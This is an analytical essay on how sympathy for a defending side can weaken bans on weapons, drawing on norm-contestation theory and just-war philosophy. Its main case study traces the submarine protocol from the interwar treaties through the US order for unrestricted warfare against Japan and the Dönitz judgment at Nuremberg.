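# How sympathetic defensive causes weaken bans on dangerous technologies, from submarines to AI

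## How bans on weapons work, and why a defender with wide support tests them

In July 2023 the United States agreed to send Ukraine cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and remain dangerous for years. By then more than a hundred states had joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans the use, stockpiling and transfer of these weapons, but the United States, Ukraine and Russia had not. Britain, Germany, Canada and Spain had joined, and their governments restated that they kept to the ban themselves but went little further in criticizing Washington.

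States have tried to ban particular weapons, or limit their use in war, for well over a century. Their agreements cover such things as poison gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships, landmines and blinding lasers. Companies that develop artificial intelligence have recently set their own limits on what customers may do with their models. People usually worry that an aggressor will ignore such limits or that a dictator will agree to them in bad faith. Ukraine raised a different worry because it wanted a banned weapon to defend itself against an invasion, and many of the states that upheld the ban wanted Ukraine to win.

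A restraint norm is a shared expectation that states or companies will leave a technology unused, or use it only within limits, whether or not a treaty contains the rule. The United States broke no treaty when it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, because it had never joined one banning them. Its officials still took care to justify the shipment, which suggests they expected others to judge them by the rule. A sympathetic defender is a party that the people who uphold a norm widely see as fighting or acting for a just, defensive cause, whether or not it deserves their sympathy. Norm erosion is a lasting fall in compliance with a norm, in condemnation of breaches, or in formal membership of a treaty that contains it. One of these can fall without the others, as when a government leaves a treaty but never uses the weapon.

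### What a breach does to a norm

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) argue in *Things we lost in the fire* that breaking a norm does not necessarily weaken it. On their account, a norm gets its force mainly from being accepted by those it binds, and only secondarily from enforcement. It remains stable as long as others still call a breach a breach and compliance stays comparatively high. It erodes when violations become widespread and nobody describes them as violations any more.

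They use torture as an example. If the United States breaks the international ban, they argue, the breach might even strengthen the ban, provided that the US government defends its conduct as a valid exemption or other states condemn it. The political scientist Max Lesch describes a similar case at the United Nations. The Committee against Torture, the expert body that monitors the torture convention, found that two countries had failed to respect the norm, and a general comment then reinforced and spelled out the ban's absolute character.

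Onlookers may learn more about a ban from a breach that its supporters excuse than from one they condemn, even if the condemned breach killed far more people. When everyone denounces an aggressor for using a banned weapon, onlookers learn something about the aggressor but not much about the ban. If a well-liked defender uses the same weapon and the ban's supporters excuse it, onlookers learn what those supporters will tolerate.

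The argument is weaker when the excuse is narrow. If everyone understands that the defender was excused because of circumstances that will hardly ever recur, the rule survives with a small exception, which is why Deitelhoff and Zimmermann count a justified exemption among the things that might strengthen a norm. The effect on the rule therefore depends largely on how rare the circumstances are, and governments often claim to be defending themselves. Vladimir Putin, for example, invoked self-defence under the United Nations Charter on the morning of the 2022 invasion.

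The aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001 offers a rough test of how much sympathy can achieve by itself, because the United States challenged both the limits on self-defence and the ban on torture. The UN Charter lets a state use force in self-defence after an armed attack, and the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that an attack by irregular fighters counts only if a state was actively and significantly involved. American governments wanted the rule to also allow force against states that willingly harboured terrorists. Other states resisted, and in 1986 France and Spain refused to let American bombers cross their airspace on the way to Libya. As Stimmer (2025) recounts in *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, the resistance subsided after 2001, when most states openly or tacitly accepted the American argument for the war in Afghanistan. But criticism of the attempt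 to loosen the torture ban intensified, and the United States largely abandoned the Bush administration's readings of the ban.

Sympathy clearly helped to widen the right of self-defence, but it was not nearly enough to loosen the ban on torture. The comparison is far from exact, because Washington argued openly for self-defence and hid the torture. The attacks also changed what governments believed about the danger from terrorism, which gave them a reason to revise a rule regardless of any sympathy for the victim.

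### Disputes over application and disputes over validity

Governments that want to escape a norm rarely say they reject it. More often they raise a dispute over application, in which they accept the norm but argue that it does not cover the present case. A dispute over validity is an argument that the norm is wrong, or that states should give it up. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and Lesch (2017), in *Unlocking the agency of the governed*, illustrate the difference with generic drugs. Someone who says that international patent rights should not exist disputes their validity, while someone who accepts patents but wants a broader exemption during a health crisis disputes their application.

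Deitelhoff and Zimmermann claim that disputes over a norm's validity weaken it. Treaty drafters cannot foresee every situation, so arguments about application are normal, and they usually end with a more exact rule. They become dangerous if they never end, because then nobody can tell what the norm requires. The 2013 paper compares two cases. Arguments about the responsibility to protect, the doctrine that outsiders should act when a state fails to protect its people from mass atrocities, mostly concerned application and strengthened the norm. The dispute over the whaling ban moved from application to validity, which weakened the ban.

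A decade later, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, compared six cases, adding torture, the duty to prosecute international crimes, privateering and the slave trade, and reached the same conclusion. They also asked what leads critics to move from disputing how a norm applies to disputing whether it is valid. In the four contemporary cases, it was how fair the critics thought the procedures of international institutions were, while in the two historical cases the challengers' relative power mattered. The fairness finding suggests a risk in making exceptions for allies, because when those who uphold a ban excuse their allies, everyone else has grounds to call it unfair.

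An open attack on a norm can also rally its supporters, as Zimmermann and colleagues noted in 2017. A sympathetic defender might therefore be a bigger problem for the norm than an open critic, because it doesn't attack the norm and so doesn't prompt supporters to rally.

The two disputes can be hard to tell apart. Stimmer objects that the answer depends on what the researcher takes a norm's core to be, and notes that Deitelhoff, Zimmermann and their co-authors concede that the line is "muddy" in practice. Under their coding, a government that ranks another norm above the responsibility to protect disputes validity, while one that objects to a particular measure, such as sanctions, disputes application. A defender who says that the ban on a weapon is right but that national survival comes first seems to dispute only its application, but is rejecting the ban's core if the states that wrote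 it intended it to hold in every war, including wars of survival.

In *Breaking the Ban?*, Schmidt and Sikkink (2019) say much the same about torture. The American argument seemed to be about application, specifically whether interrogators could torture terrorists in extremely urgent situations. But the torture convention allows no exceptions, so arguing for one challenged the core of the norm, and Schmidt and Sikkink call the policy "covert validity contestation". Flat bans on weapons have the same problem. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect fewer arguments about application when rules are precise or only require states to refrain from something. A defender who wants a banned weapon therefore has few arguments that stop short of challenging the ban itself.

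Stimmer instead asks whether governments agree on which rule governs a case, and whether they agree on what to do about it. Agreement on both produces a clear precedent. The combination most relevant to sympathetic defenders is agreement on the act without agreement on the rule, which Stimmer calls norm neglect. In 2011 Russia and China let the Security Council set up a no-fly zone over Libya without accepting the responsibility to protect as the reason. China pointed to special circumstances, and Russia later resisted resolutions on Syria by arguing that the toppling of the Libyan government had gone beyond what it had agreed to. Allies who let a shipment of banned weapons pass without saying why similarly set a precedent without making clear what it permits.

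Researchers have not agreed on how to tell a strong norm from a weak one. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of norm strength and erosion in international relations*, surveyed the field for an Oxford handbook and found that assessments vary widely and often conflict. Some scholars look at a norm's legal form, others at compliance or whether governments profess to agree with it, and many combine these measures. Lesch and Zimmermann group the competing explanations for norm strength and erosion under power, socialisation and stigma, contestation, precedent, and law and institutions. They would like research to combine these explanations and identify when a norm reaches a turning point.

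Researchers disagree about how readily norms die, and the dispute bears directly on weapons. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, hold that norms can die when the challengers are stronger than the defenders. A precise norm dies if its surroundings change, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, while a vague norm in a stable setting only shrinks in scope. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, re-examined four supposed deaths and found obsolescence, replacement and modification instead. One of the four was the norm against unrestricted submarine warfare, the sinking of merchant ships without warning or care for the safety of those aboard, which Panke and Petersohn had earlier counted as lost. Percy and Sandholtz consider compliance a poor gauge of a norm's strength, since norms belong to larger structures of rules and can recover from many violations.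 *Resiliency dynamics of norm clusters* (2018) develops the same idea by comparing the norm of nuclear disarmament, which has the non-proliferation regime around it, with the norm against assassinating foreign adversaries, which has no such support.

Compliance still matters for a weapons ban, though, because a rule that states all endorse in speeches but break in war does very little to protect people from cluster bomblets.

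### Just causes and equal rules

The laws of war separate the rules on when a state may go to war, called *jus ad bellum*, from the rules on how anyone may fight once a war has begun, called *jus in bello*. Under the principle of equal application, the rules for fighting bind aggressor and defender alike. A state under invasion has the right to fight back, but its just cause gives it no extra right to use poison gas.

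The philosopher Michael Walzer gave the best-known modern defence of this separation in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer argues that political leaders choose wars and soldiers do not, so starting an unjust war is the leaders' crime. Soldiers on both sides are mostly there because of conscription, loyalty or patriotism. Each is a danger to the other, so each may kill the other, and both must observe the same limits. Walzer warns that if only one side had rights in battle, war would become a matter of crime and punishment, and the limits that both armies can recognise would disappear.

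Walzer rejects what he calls the sliding scale, the idea that the more just the cause, the more rules its soldiers may break, because it erodes the rules for anyone convinced of being in the right. He allows one exception, supreme emergency, in which a threat to a community's survival permits breaking rules that otherwise hold.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks the moral half of Walzer's case is false. He set out his objection in "The Ethics of Killing in War" (2004) and at greater length in *Killing in War* (2009). A murderer whose victim fights back does not gain a right to kill the victim in self-defence. McMahan argues that people become legitimate targets by being responsible for a wrongful threat, not merely by being dangerous. Soldiers who defend a country against invasion, within the limits of what defence requires, bear no such responsibility and so keep their right not to be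 killed. The invaders therefore do wrong when they kill defenders, even if they follow the rules of war, and the two sides' soldiers are not morally equal. Survey experiments suggest that many ordinary people share this intuition, because respondents are more lenient when the cause is just.

McMahan denies that the two sides in a war are morally equal, but he concludes that for now the law should treat them alike, to limit the damage. Nearly every army believes that it is on the just side, and no impartial court decides the matter while the fighting lasts, so both sides would use any extra permissions the law gave to the just side. And if the law made soldiers criminals merely for fighting in an unjust war, they would have less reason to surrender or to spare prisoners, because they would already face punishment.

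Walzer and McMahan defend much the same law, but they disagree about whether a sympathetic defender can have a special moral claim to a banned weapon. For Walzer, outside a supreme emergency, the defender's claim is no better than the aggressor's. For McMahan, the defender may have a real moral claim that lawmakers must still refuse for the sake of other wars and other defenders, so people who find that claim compelling are not confused. His argument gives defenders much less support where a ban protects civilians, because the asymmetry he describes is mainly between soldiers. A child who picks up an unexploded bomblet ten years after a war bears no responsibility for any wrongful threat, whichever side fired it.

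### From a forgiven breach to a weaker norm

McMahan worries that the wrong people will use extra permissions. A forgiven breach could lead to this in three ways.

The states that guard a norm may say nothing, and their silence is hard to interpret. Stimmer treats silence as indecision while several readings of a rule still compete, and as tacit approval once one reading looks likely to prevail, because a government that disagrees then has good reason to object before an unwelcome precedent forms. Similarly, under customary law, a state that wants to stay outside a new rule has to keep objecting to it. But guardians who like the defender also have a reason to stay silent that is unrelated to the rule, because they do not want to embarrass a friend in the middle of a war. Outsiders cannot tell which motive is at work, and may mistake the silence for consent.

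Other states may cite an exception as a precedent, so its sponsors usually call it unique. When the United States recognised Kosovo's independence from Serbia in 2008, its ambassador to the United Nations, Zalmay Khalilzad, said that Washington would not accept Kosovo as a precedent for any other dispute. Putin answered that there was nothing so special about Kosovo. That August Russia recognised South Ossetia and Abkhazia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, and President Dmitry Medvedev argued in the *Financial Times* that nobody could now deny their peoples what the West had granted the Kosovo Albanians. Russia had its own reasons for wanting Georgia divided, and may have used Kosovo only to justify its decision.

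The defender's neighbours may copy it, since states that face the same enemy can tell themselves that the same excuse covers them. They often train with the defender and buy the same equipment. The closest evidence again comes from torture, though it concerns partners more than neighbours. The Central Intelligence Agency's secret detention programme held at least 119 prisoners, with the active cooperation of forty foreign governments and Hong Kong. Schmidt and Sikkink found that the collaborating states appear to have committed more human rights abuses afterwards, while global trends did not change. Elsewhere the norm held or even grew stronger. No state withdrew from the torture convention, and after 2000 twenty-six countries formally objected to reservations that would have severely weakened it, when such objections had previously been few. *Contestation from Within* (Lesch, Zimmermann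 and Deitelhoff, 2024) likewise concludes that the American challenge did not spread, and gives part of the credit to the less hierarchical setting of the human rights treaty bodies. A norm can therefore weaken among the states closest to a breach without the worldwide average showing it.

This is hard to establish in a real war, because when a defender uses a banned weapon, the aggressor has usually used it already, and the weapon usually works. Either fact could weaken the norm, even if sympathy for the defender played no part. Three questions help separate these explanations.

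To judge whether an act weakened a ban, we need to know what the ban required and which states followed it. Some apparent breaches are lawful because the state never joined the treaty or because the treaty has a gap. And if few states followed a norm beforehand, a breach could weaken it only a little further.

*Did other states relax after the defender did, and did they cite the defender?* Timing alone is weak evidence, because two states may respond to the same threat in the same year. A citation is better evidence, though it may be a pretext, as citing Kosovo perhaps was. The strongest evidence would be a state that had no pressing reason of its own to relax, but did so after the defender and named the defender as its reason.

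*Could the aggressor's breach or the weapon's military value explain the change just as well as sympathy?* If governments that don't favor the defender relax their opposition to the weapon as quickly as its friends do, sympathy explains little. If those who uphold a ban denounce the aggressor for using a weapon but say nothing when the defender uses it in the same war, the weapon's usefulness cannot explain the difference. The fact that the aggressor used it first still might, unless they have also denounced retaliation by parties they did not like.

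## Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1919 to 1946

The United States went to war with Germany in 1917 over unrestricted submarine warfare, and American leaders spent the next two decades condemning the practice. On 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the first Japanese bombs fell on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan, setting aside a rule that the United States had done as much as any country to write. This case is easier to test than most because the Navy's planning papers show what it intended before the attack, and an international court had to decide in 1946 what the rule still required.

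### From cruiser rules to the 1936 Protocol

The rules on attacking merchant ships began as naval customs for surface warships. A warship that met a merchant ship had to signal it to stop and send a party aboard to inspect its papers and cargo, a procedure called visit and search. If the ship belonged to the enemy, or was a neutral carrying war supplies to the enemy, the warship's captain could capture it and would normally bring it into port. He could sink it only as a last resort, after moving the passengers, the crew and the ship's papers to safety. Naval writers call these the cruiser rules.

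German submarines brought Britain close to defeat in the First World War. They sank over 11 million tons of Allied and neutral merchant ships, according to Mallison's *Studies in the Law of Naval Warfare* (1966). At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921 and 1922, Britain therefore proposed abolishing submarines. Its delegate Lord Lee called the submarine "a weapon of murder and piracy". The French, Italian, Japanese and American delegations deplored what Germany had done but wanted to keep their own submarines. The American delegation's advisers reported that the public would bring down any administration that tried to authorize unlimited submarine warfare.

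Elihu Root, a former US Secretary of State, drafted a treaty that applied the cruiser rules to submarines. If a submarine could not follow them, it had to let the merchant ship go. Anyone who broke the rules could stand trial as if for piracy, even if a superior had given the order. Mallison and Mallison recount in *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II* that the head of the Italian delegation suggested defining "merchant ship". Root replied that no term in international law was better understood and that a definition would only confuse it. The conference left the term undefined, and lawyers have argued about it ever since. France then refused to ratify the treaty, the other powers followed, and it never took effect.

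The naval powers tried again in Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which required submarines to follow the same law as surface ships in dealing with merchant ships. No warship could sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers, crew and papers in "a place of safety". A lifeboat counted only if land or another ship was near enough to make the people in it safe in the sea and weather at the time. The two exceptions were for ships that persistently refused to stop after a proper summons and ships that actively resisted visit or search.

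Article 22 omitted Root's piracy clause. The lawyers who drafted it also recorded that a ship did not count as a merchant vessel if it was "at the moment participating in hostilities" in a way that made it lose its immunity. They did not list which kinds of participation they meant.

Most of the 1930 treaty expired at the end of 1936, but Article 22 had no time limit. To bring in more states, the parties repeated its text in the London Submarine Protocol, which they signed on 6 November 1936. Germany was the first outside power to accept it. By July 1938 the Protocol had 11 signatories and 37 further members, a minister told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1938). Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States, whose navies matter most to what followed, had all joined.

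### Why submarines could hardly obey

A submarine depends on staying hidden, but the Protocol required it to surface before it could do anything to a merchant ship. On the surface, it was slower than a destroyer and easy to damage with gunfire. It had few men to spare for sailing a captured ship into port, and almost no room for the people it was supposed to rescue. Britain had exploited submarines' vulnerability on the surface in the First World War with Q-ships, heavily armed warships disguised as merchantmen. A submarine that surfaced to visit and search one became, in Mallison's words, "a nearly helpless object of attack".

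Real merchant ships could be dangerous too. Neither Article 22 nor the Protocol forbade them to carry guns or radios. A single gun could sink a submarine that had surfaced to give a warning. Even an unarmed ship could radio a submarine's position, and if aircraft or destroyers were close enough, the submarine might have to dive before it had finished moving the merchant crew to safety.

Before the war, the US submarine force concluded in its doctrine of April 1939 that submarines could not work effectively against merchant ships under the treaty without undue risk of destruction. It therefore told commanders to attack only convoys and ships that they had positively identified as armed enemies, unless higher authority ordered unrestricted warfare "as a last resort". Three American naval officers who later observed the trial of the German admiral Karl Dönitz also concluded, in a report that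 appears in the Navy Department Library's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz* (1946), that the treaty had made effective submarine warfare against commerce impossible.

But a navy could still have obeyed the rule by leaving most merchant ships alone. Root's draft had required any submarine that could not follow the procedure to do so. The Protocol was impractical only for navies that intended to use submarines against trade, as both the German and American navies did by 1941.

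### Germany and Britain, 1939 to 1940

When the war began, Germany's prize ordinance for submarine commanders included the Protocol, and many of them tried to follow it. *The 1942 Laconia Order* (Bennett 2011) describes how the commander of U-48 gave bandages and bread to survivors of the British steamer *Firby* and promised to radio Winston Churchill to ask him to rescue them. Churchill confirmed to Parliament that the message had arrived. The one glaring exception came in the first days of the war, when a submarine torpedoed the passenger liner *Athenia*, apparently after mistaking it for an armed cruiser. The German navy altered the submarine's log to hide what had happened.

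The German command then removed the restrictions one at a time. In late September 1939 it allowed attacks on darkened ships in the English Channel, including neutral ones, and on ships that used their radios when ordered to stop. On 17 October it ordered attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships, although it kept some protection for passenger liners until November. On 24 November it warned neutrals that it could no longer guarantee their safety around the British Isles and off the French coast.

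In January 1940 Germany authorised submarines to sink ships without warning in coastal waters wherever it could plausibly blame a mine. Commanders had to fire only when nobody would see the torpedo's wake, and they had to falsify their logs. The order exempted American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships. Germany evidently still expected neutral states to condemn such attacks, since it tried to hide the attacks from them. By the late summer of 1940, Bennett writes, Germany had effectively renounced the Protocol.

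Britain's conduct is harder to classify. In a 1938 handbook, the Admiralty told merchant captains they could fire on a submarine before it attacked or demanded surrender if the enemy had begun sinking ships without warning. Soon after the war began, the Admiralty armed merchant ships, put many of them in convoys and ordered them to radio the position of any submarine they sighted. On 1 October 1939 it announced that it had told merchant ships to ram submarines if they could.

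None of this violated the Protocol, which regulated warships and did not limit how merchant ships defended themselves. But it greatly weakened the Protocol's protection of merchant ships in practice, because a ship with orders to ram was arguably taking part in hostilities, a phrase whose meaning the drafters had left open in 1930. Germany claimed that its own measures were retaliation for Britain's. The American observers at Nuremberg compared the two countries to boxers who each expected the other to strike "the first foul blow", and found the evidence on timing too unclear to show which had struck first.

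On 8 May 1940, a month after Germany invaded Denmark and Norway, the Admiralty ordered the sinking of all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between those two countries. Within those limits, the order amounted to unrestricted warfare. The legal scholar Robert Tucker, whom Mallison and Mallison quote, thought that by the final stages of the war British measures against enemy shipping were "only barely distinguishable" from an unrestricted policy.

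Sympathy for Britain may have made all this easier to accept, but the British case is weak evidence of that. Germany had been sinking British merchant ships without warning for more than six months before the Skagerrak order, so Germany's earlier breach explains the order at least as well as sympathy does.

### The American order and the plans behind it

The American case allows a better test, because the planning papers show what the Navy was planning before anyone had attacked the United States. The historian Joel Holwitt's *Execute Against Japan* (2009) is the fullest study of these papers.

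For most of the interwar period, the U.S. Navy planned to use submarines to scout for the fleet and attack enemy warships, not merchant ships. War Plan Orange, its plan for a war with Japan, called for a blockade because Japan had to import oil, metals and much of its food by sea. Surface ships would enforce the blockade under the cruiser rules after the American fleet had beaten the Japanese fleet.

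In November 1940 Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, wrote the memorandum that became known as Plan Dog. Stark recommended that if the United States had to fight both Germany and Japan, it should defeat Germany first and hold Japan back with an economic blockade. This would leave too few surface ships in the western Pacific to enforce the blockade. Submarines could operate there, but they were unlikely to survive if they had to surface and stop each ship. Plan Dog therefore implied unrestricted submarine warfare.

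Navy planners made this explicit over the following year. Stark's next plan allowed commanders to set up "strategical areas" from which they would exclude merchant ships. Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, saw an opportunity and pointed out how much his submarines could achieve if they could wage "unrestricted" war, but added that they would obey existing instructions unless he received other orders. Stark replied that the problem of sinking merchant ships without warning was unlikely to arise, because the Japanese navy would probably operate or control all shipping within Hart's reach.

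In his answer, Stark kept the rule but disputed how it applied, and on his reading it protected no ships. Later in 1941 the Naval War College advised the Navy to declare war zones instead of a formal blockade, and Stark and his chief planner, Richmond Kelly Turner, agreed to do so as soon as war broke out. At the end of November, with negotiations in Washington at an impasse, Stark told Hart that if war came he would have authority to wage unrestricted submarine and air warfare.

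At 5.52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, the US Navy ordered its forces to "Execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare." Holwitt attributes the decision to decades of planning for a blockade, twenty years of unworkable treaties and a final year of strategic planning and ethical debate among naval officers. He concludes that the Navy did not make it "on a whim or in reprisal". The officers made the decision almost entirely outside the civilian chain of command, and it contradicted what the President and the State Department had been saying in public.

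Stark's order was very probably not a reprisal, because the Navy had already planned to wage unrestricted warfare whatever Japan did. Within minutes of the attack on Pearl Harbor, a Japanese submarine sank the *Cynthia Olson*, an unarmed American merchant ship, which would have given the United States a good reason to retaliate in kind. But Washington probably did not know about the sinking when Stark sent the order.

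The decision therefore came from the submarine's expected usefulness and the Navy's weakness in the western Pacific, not from the defensive cause. Holwitt suspects that the United States would eventually have adopted unrestricted warfare anyway. Under the 1939 doctrine, American submarines would have had to spare unarmed ships sailing alone, which is how most Japanese merchant ships sailed until March 1944.

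The attack on Pearl Harbor made the order for unrestricted submarine warfare easy to accept. Dick Voge, who commanded the submarine *Sealion*, recalled that the order was as startling as the attack itself, because submariners had prepared for what he called "an ethical war". Yet the submariners at Pearl Harbor took it up eagerly. One of them, Barney Sieglaff, asked after the war who could have had moral qualms about killing Japanese after a sneak attack, and added that every Japanese ship was engaged in the war effort in some way. His first reason was anger at the aggressor. His second was Stark's argument about application, which a navy that had started the war could have made just as easily.

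Pearl Harbor was only one of the things that made the order acceptable. Holwitt thinks that two years of German unrestricted warfare had already made an American campaign seem more permissible, even though Roosevelt had condemned Germany for it. There were also very few outsiders to object, because almost no neutral shipping was left in the Pacific in 1941. Mallison and Mallison identify Soviet ships crossing the North Pacific as the only significant exception. In 1917, by contrast, German submarines had sunk American ships while the United States was neutral. The order was also secret, so other governments had little to respond to at first. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they excused the United States out of sympathy.

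### What the campaign did

American submarines achieved little in the first year, largely because their torpedoes ran too deep, exploded early or failed to explode. The Navy had given up the rule because it expected the weapon to work, but it did not fix the torpedoes until October 1943, almost two years later.

Over the whole war, American submarines sank 1,113 merchant ships totaling 4,779,902 tons, according to Holwitt. Japan had started the war with 6,337,000 tons of merchant shipping and built more during it. Mallison puts the submarines' total higher, at about 5.4 million tons, or about 60 percent of the roughly 9 million tons of Japanese merchant shipping destroyed in the war. After the surrender, the Japanese cabinet told parliament that the loss of shipping had been the greatest cause of defeat.

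Of the 122,000 sailors in the Japanese merchant marine, 27,000 died and another 89,000 were wounded or otherwise incapacitated. Holwitt does not separate the sailors killed by submarines from those killed by aircraft or mines, so submarines killed at most 27,000. For comparison, the British merchant marine lost almost 33,000 of the 185,000 sailors who went to sea. Holwitt believes the blockade did more harm on land, where it contributed to hunger and disease among Japanese soldiers and civilians, but nobody knows how many people died as a result.

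The Navy never told its commanders what limits applied once the old one was gone. Its revised legal instructions, issued in April 1944 after more than two years of unrestricted warfare, still required American submarines to follow Article 22. In late 1943 Slade Cutter, one of the most successful commanders, sank three Japanese fishing boats in three days, left no survivors and was disgusted by it. He asked Admiral Charles Lockwood, the head of the Pacific submarine force, what to do about such boats, and Lockwood replied, "let your conscience be your guide." Cutter stopped attacking them, but some other commanders continued.

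In January 1943 Dudley Morton of the submarine *Wahoo* sank the transport *Buyo Maru* and ordered his crew to fire on the survivors and their lifeboats. He reasoned that every soldier who reached shore could kill an American. Many of the men in the water were Indian prisoners of war whom Japan had captured at Singapore. The dead included 195 Indians and 87 Japanese, some killed by the gunfire and others by the torpedo, drowning or fighting among the survivors. The Navy never censured Morton.

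Holwitt's claim that the shooting was a direct consequence of the decision to wage unrestricted warfare seems too strong. He also accepts that Morton might have fired on the survivors even after a lawful sinking, and few other commanders followed Morton's example. But Morton did extend the official argument for sinking ships to the people who had been aboard, and the Navy had given no guidance ruling this out.

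### Dönitz at Nuremberg

Karl Dönitz commanded Germany's submarines from the start of the war, became head of the navy in 1943 and briefly succeeded Hitler in 1945. The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, where American, British, French and Soviet judges tried the leading Nazis, considered three counts against him: planning aggressive war, waging it, and war crimes. The war crimes count included unrestricted submarine warfare in breach of the 1936 Protocol.

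The tribunal noted that Britain had armed its merchant ships, often sailed them in escorted convoys, and ordered them to report submarines and ram them. In these circumstances, the judges declined to convict Dönitz over attacks on armed British merchant ships.

The judges ruled differently on neutral ships, which Germany had sunk without warning inside large operational zones it had declared. They pointed out that both sides had used such zones in the First World War, and that the governments that drew up the texts of 1922, 1930 and 1936 knew this but made no exception for the zones. They therefore found that Dönitz's order to sink neutral ships in the zones violated the Protocol.

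The prosecution also accused Dönitz of ordering his crews to kill survivors. Its main evidence was the Laconia order of September 1942. A German submarine had sunk the British troopship *Laconia*, found Italian prisoners of war among the survivors and begun a rescue with other submarines. After an American bomber attacked them, Dönitz forbade rescue altogether, in language some people read as an invitation to murder. The tribunal found the evidence for that reading insufficient, but said such ambiguous orders deserved "the strongest censure".

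The tribunal did find that Dönitz had further violated the Protocol by ordering crews not to carry out its rescue provisions. The defence argued that a submarine's own safety comes first and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The judges allowed that this might be true, but said that under the Protocol a commander who could not rescue the people aboard a ship was not allowed to sink it and should have let it pass.

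The tribunal acquitted Dönitz of planning aggressive war but convicted him of waging it and of war crimes, and sentenced him to ten years in prison. But it said it had not based the sentence on his breaches of the law of submarine warfare, citing "all the facts proved", and in particular the Skagerrak order and the written answers of Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet.

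Otto Kranzbühler, the German naval lawyer who defended Dönitz, obtained Nimitz's answers. According to Harbin, a US Navy lawyer, in *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"*, Kranzbühler came across a small book on the Pacific war in an American library and asked the court to put written questions to Nimitz. The American judge Francis Biddle settled a long argument over the request by insisting that the questions be sent. Nimitz replied that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. American submarines attacked merchant ships without warning, except for hospital ships and others under safe conduct. In general, they did not rescue survivors if doing so would have put the submarine at undue additional risk or kept it from its mission. Nimitz defended the attacks by saying that Japanese merchant ships usually carried guns and attacked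 submarines by any means they had.

In his closing speech (Nuremberg Trials Project, *Transcript for IMT*, 1946), Kranzbühler used Nimitz's account of rescue as evidence that all navies put the safety of the submarine and its mission first. By this reasoning, if every major navy read the law this way, Dönitz had not broken it. Kranzbühler also quoted the chief American prosecutor, Robert Jackson, on how international law grows through the actions of governments.

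Nimitz's answers affected Dönitz's sentence, and the tribunal cited the Skagerrak order alongside them. The answers did not acquit him, though people often say they did. The tribunal rejected Kranzbühler's legal argument and found that Dönitz had violated the Protocol. It cleared him over armed British ships, but its stated reasons came from British practice in the Atlantic, and it did not mention Nimitz there.

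Harbin makes the more careful claim that a breach of the Protocol became "an unpunishable offense". That fairly describes what happened to Dönitz, but Harbin then treats Nimitz's answers as proof that the law itself was impractical, a conclusion the judges did not draw. The judgment does not state what sentence Dönitz would otherwise have received, so no one can say how many years the answers saved him. Mallison and Mallison read the sentence as resting entirely on the conviction for waging aggressive war. However, the judgment set aside only the breaches of submarine law, and the war crimes count included other charges, such as responsibility for Hitler's order to kill captured commandos.

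If the judges had punished Dönitz for a practice that the United States had followed throughout the Pacific war, they would have applied the Protocol only to the losing side. Jackson had argued in 1945 that if treaty violations were crimes, they were crimes whoever committed them. The tribunal avoided a double standard by leaving Dönitz's breach unpunished, so neither the aggressor nor the defender was punished for the practice.

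The Allies were less lenient about the killing of survivors. In March 1944 the crew of U-852, under Heinz Eck, sank the Greek steamer *Peleus* and spent about five hours firing at the wreckage and rafts that survivors were clinging to. A British military court sentenced Eck and two others to death. The prosecutors said they were accusing the men of killing survivors, not of sinking the ship without warning.

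But this part of the law was applied one-sidedly. Mallison and Mallison describe how American aircraft and torpedo boats killed survivors of Japanese transports after the Battle of the Bismarck Sea in March 1943, and condemn the failure to investigate or charge anyone. Unlike with the sinkings, sympathy could explain why the Allies let these killings pass. So could victory, since the winners ran the courts and had little wish to prosecute their own men.

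### The rule after 1945

No later treaty has replaced the Protocol. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade still lists it as in force, and the legal database lagen.nu lists 53 parties. In 1994, legal and naval experts restated the law of naval war in the San Remo Manual. The manual does not bind states, but navies and lawyers often consult it. It applies the same rules to submarines as to surface ships, and its commentary treats the Protocol as current law.

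Formal membership has therefore held up, but compliance collapsed in the one war that seriously tested it. Panke and Petersohn counted the norm as dead and Percy and Sandholtz disagreed, but much of their disagreement depends on which of these measures one uses. Condemnation has partly survived. During the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s, the two sides attacked more than four hundred merchant ships, almost all of them neutral, mostly with aircraft, missiles, mines and small boats. The UN Security Council deplored the attacks on neutral shipping. This is consistent with the distinction the Nuremberg judges drew between neutral ships, which kept their protection, and armed enemy ships, which had largely lost it.

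Lawyers disagree about what the Protocol forbids because they disagree about what counts as a merchant ship, a question Root declined to answer in 1922. Tucker read the words in their ordinary sense. Under that reading, both the German and American campaigns violated the rule. Holwitt also considers the American campaign a clear violation.

Mallison and Mallison argue that the term "merchant vessel" never covered ships taking part in a war effort. They cite the drafters' 1930 statement and the fact that Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States all came to treat such ships as targets. They fault the Nuremberg tribunal for convicting Dönitz over attacks on neutral ships, because Britain had by then drawn almost all neutral shipping in the Atlantic into its own service. From the summer of 1940, Britain refused port facilities throughout the Commonwealth to any ship without a British warrant.

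They can cite the drafters in support of their reading, but they extend it a long way. The jurists of 1930 wrote of ships participating in hostilities "at the moment", which fits a ship trying to ram a submarine better than one carrying rice to Osaka. The agreement among the four navies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because governments that are all breaking a rule have an interest in deciding that it never applied. Germany announced its first danger zone in November 1939, months before the British warrant scheme existed.

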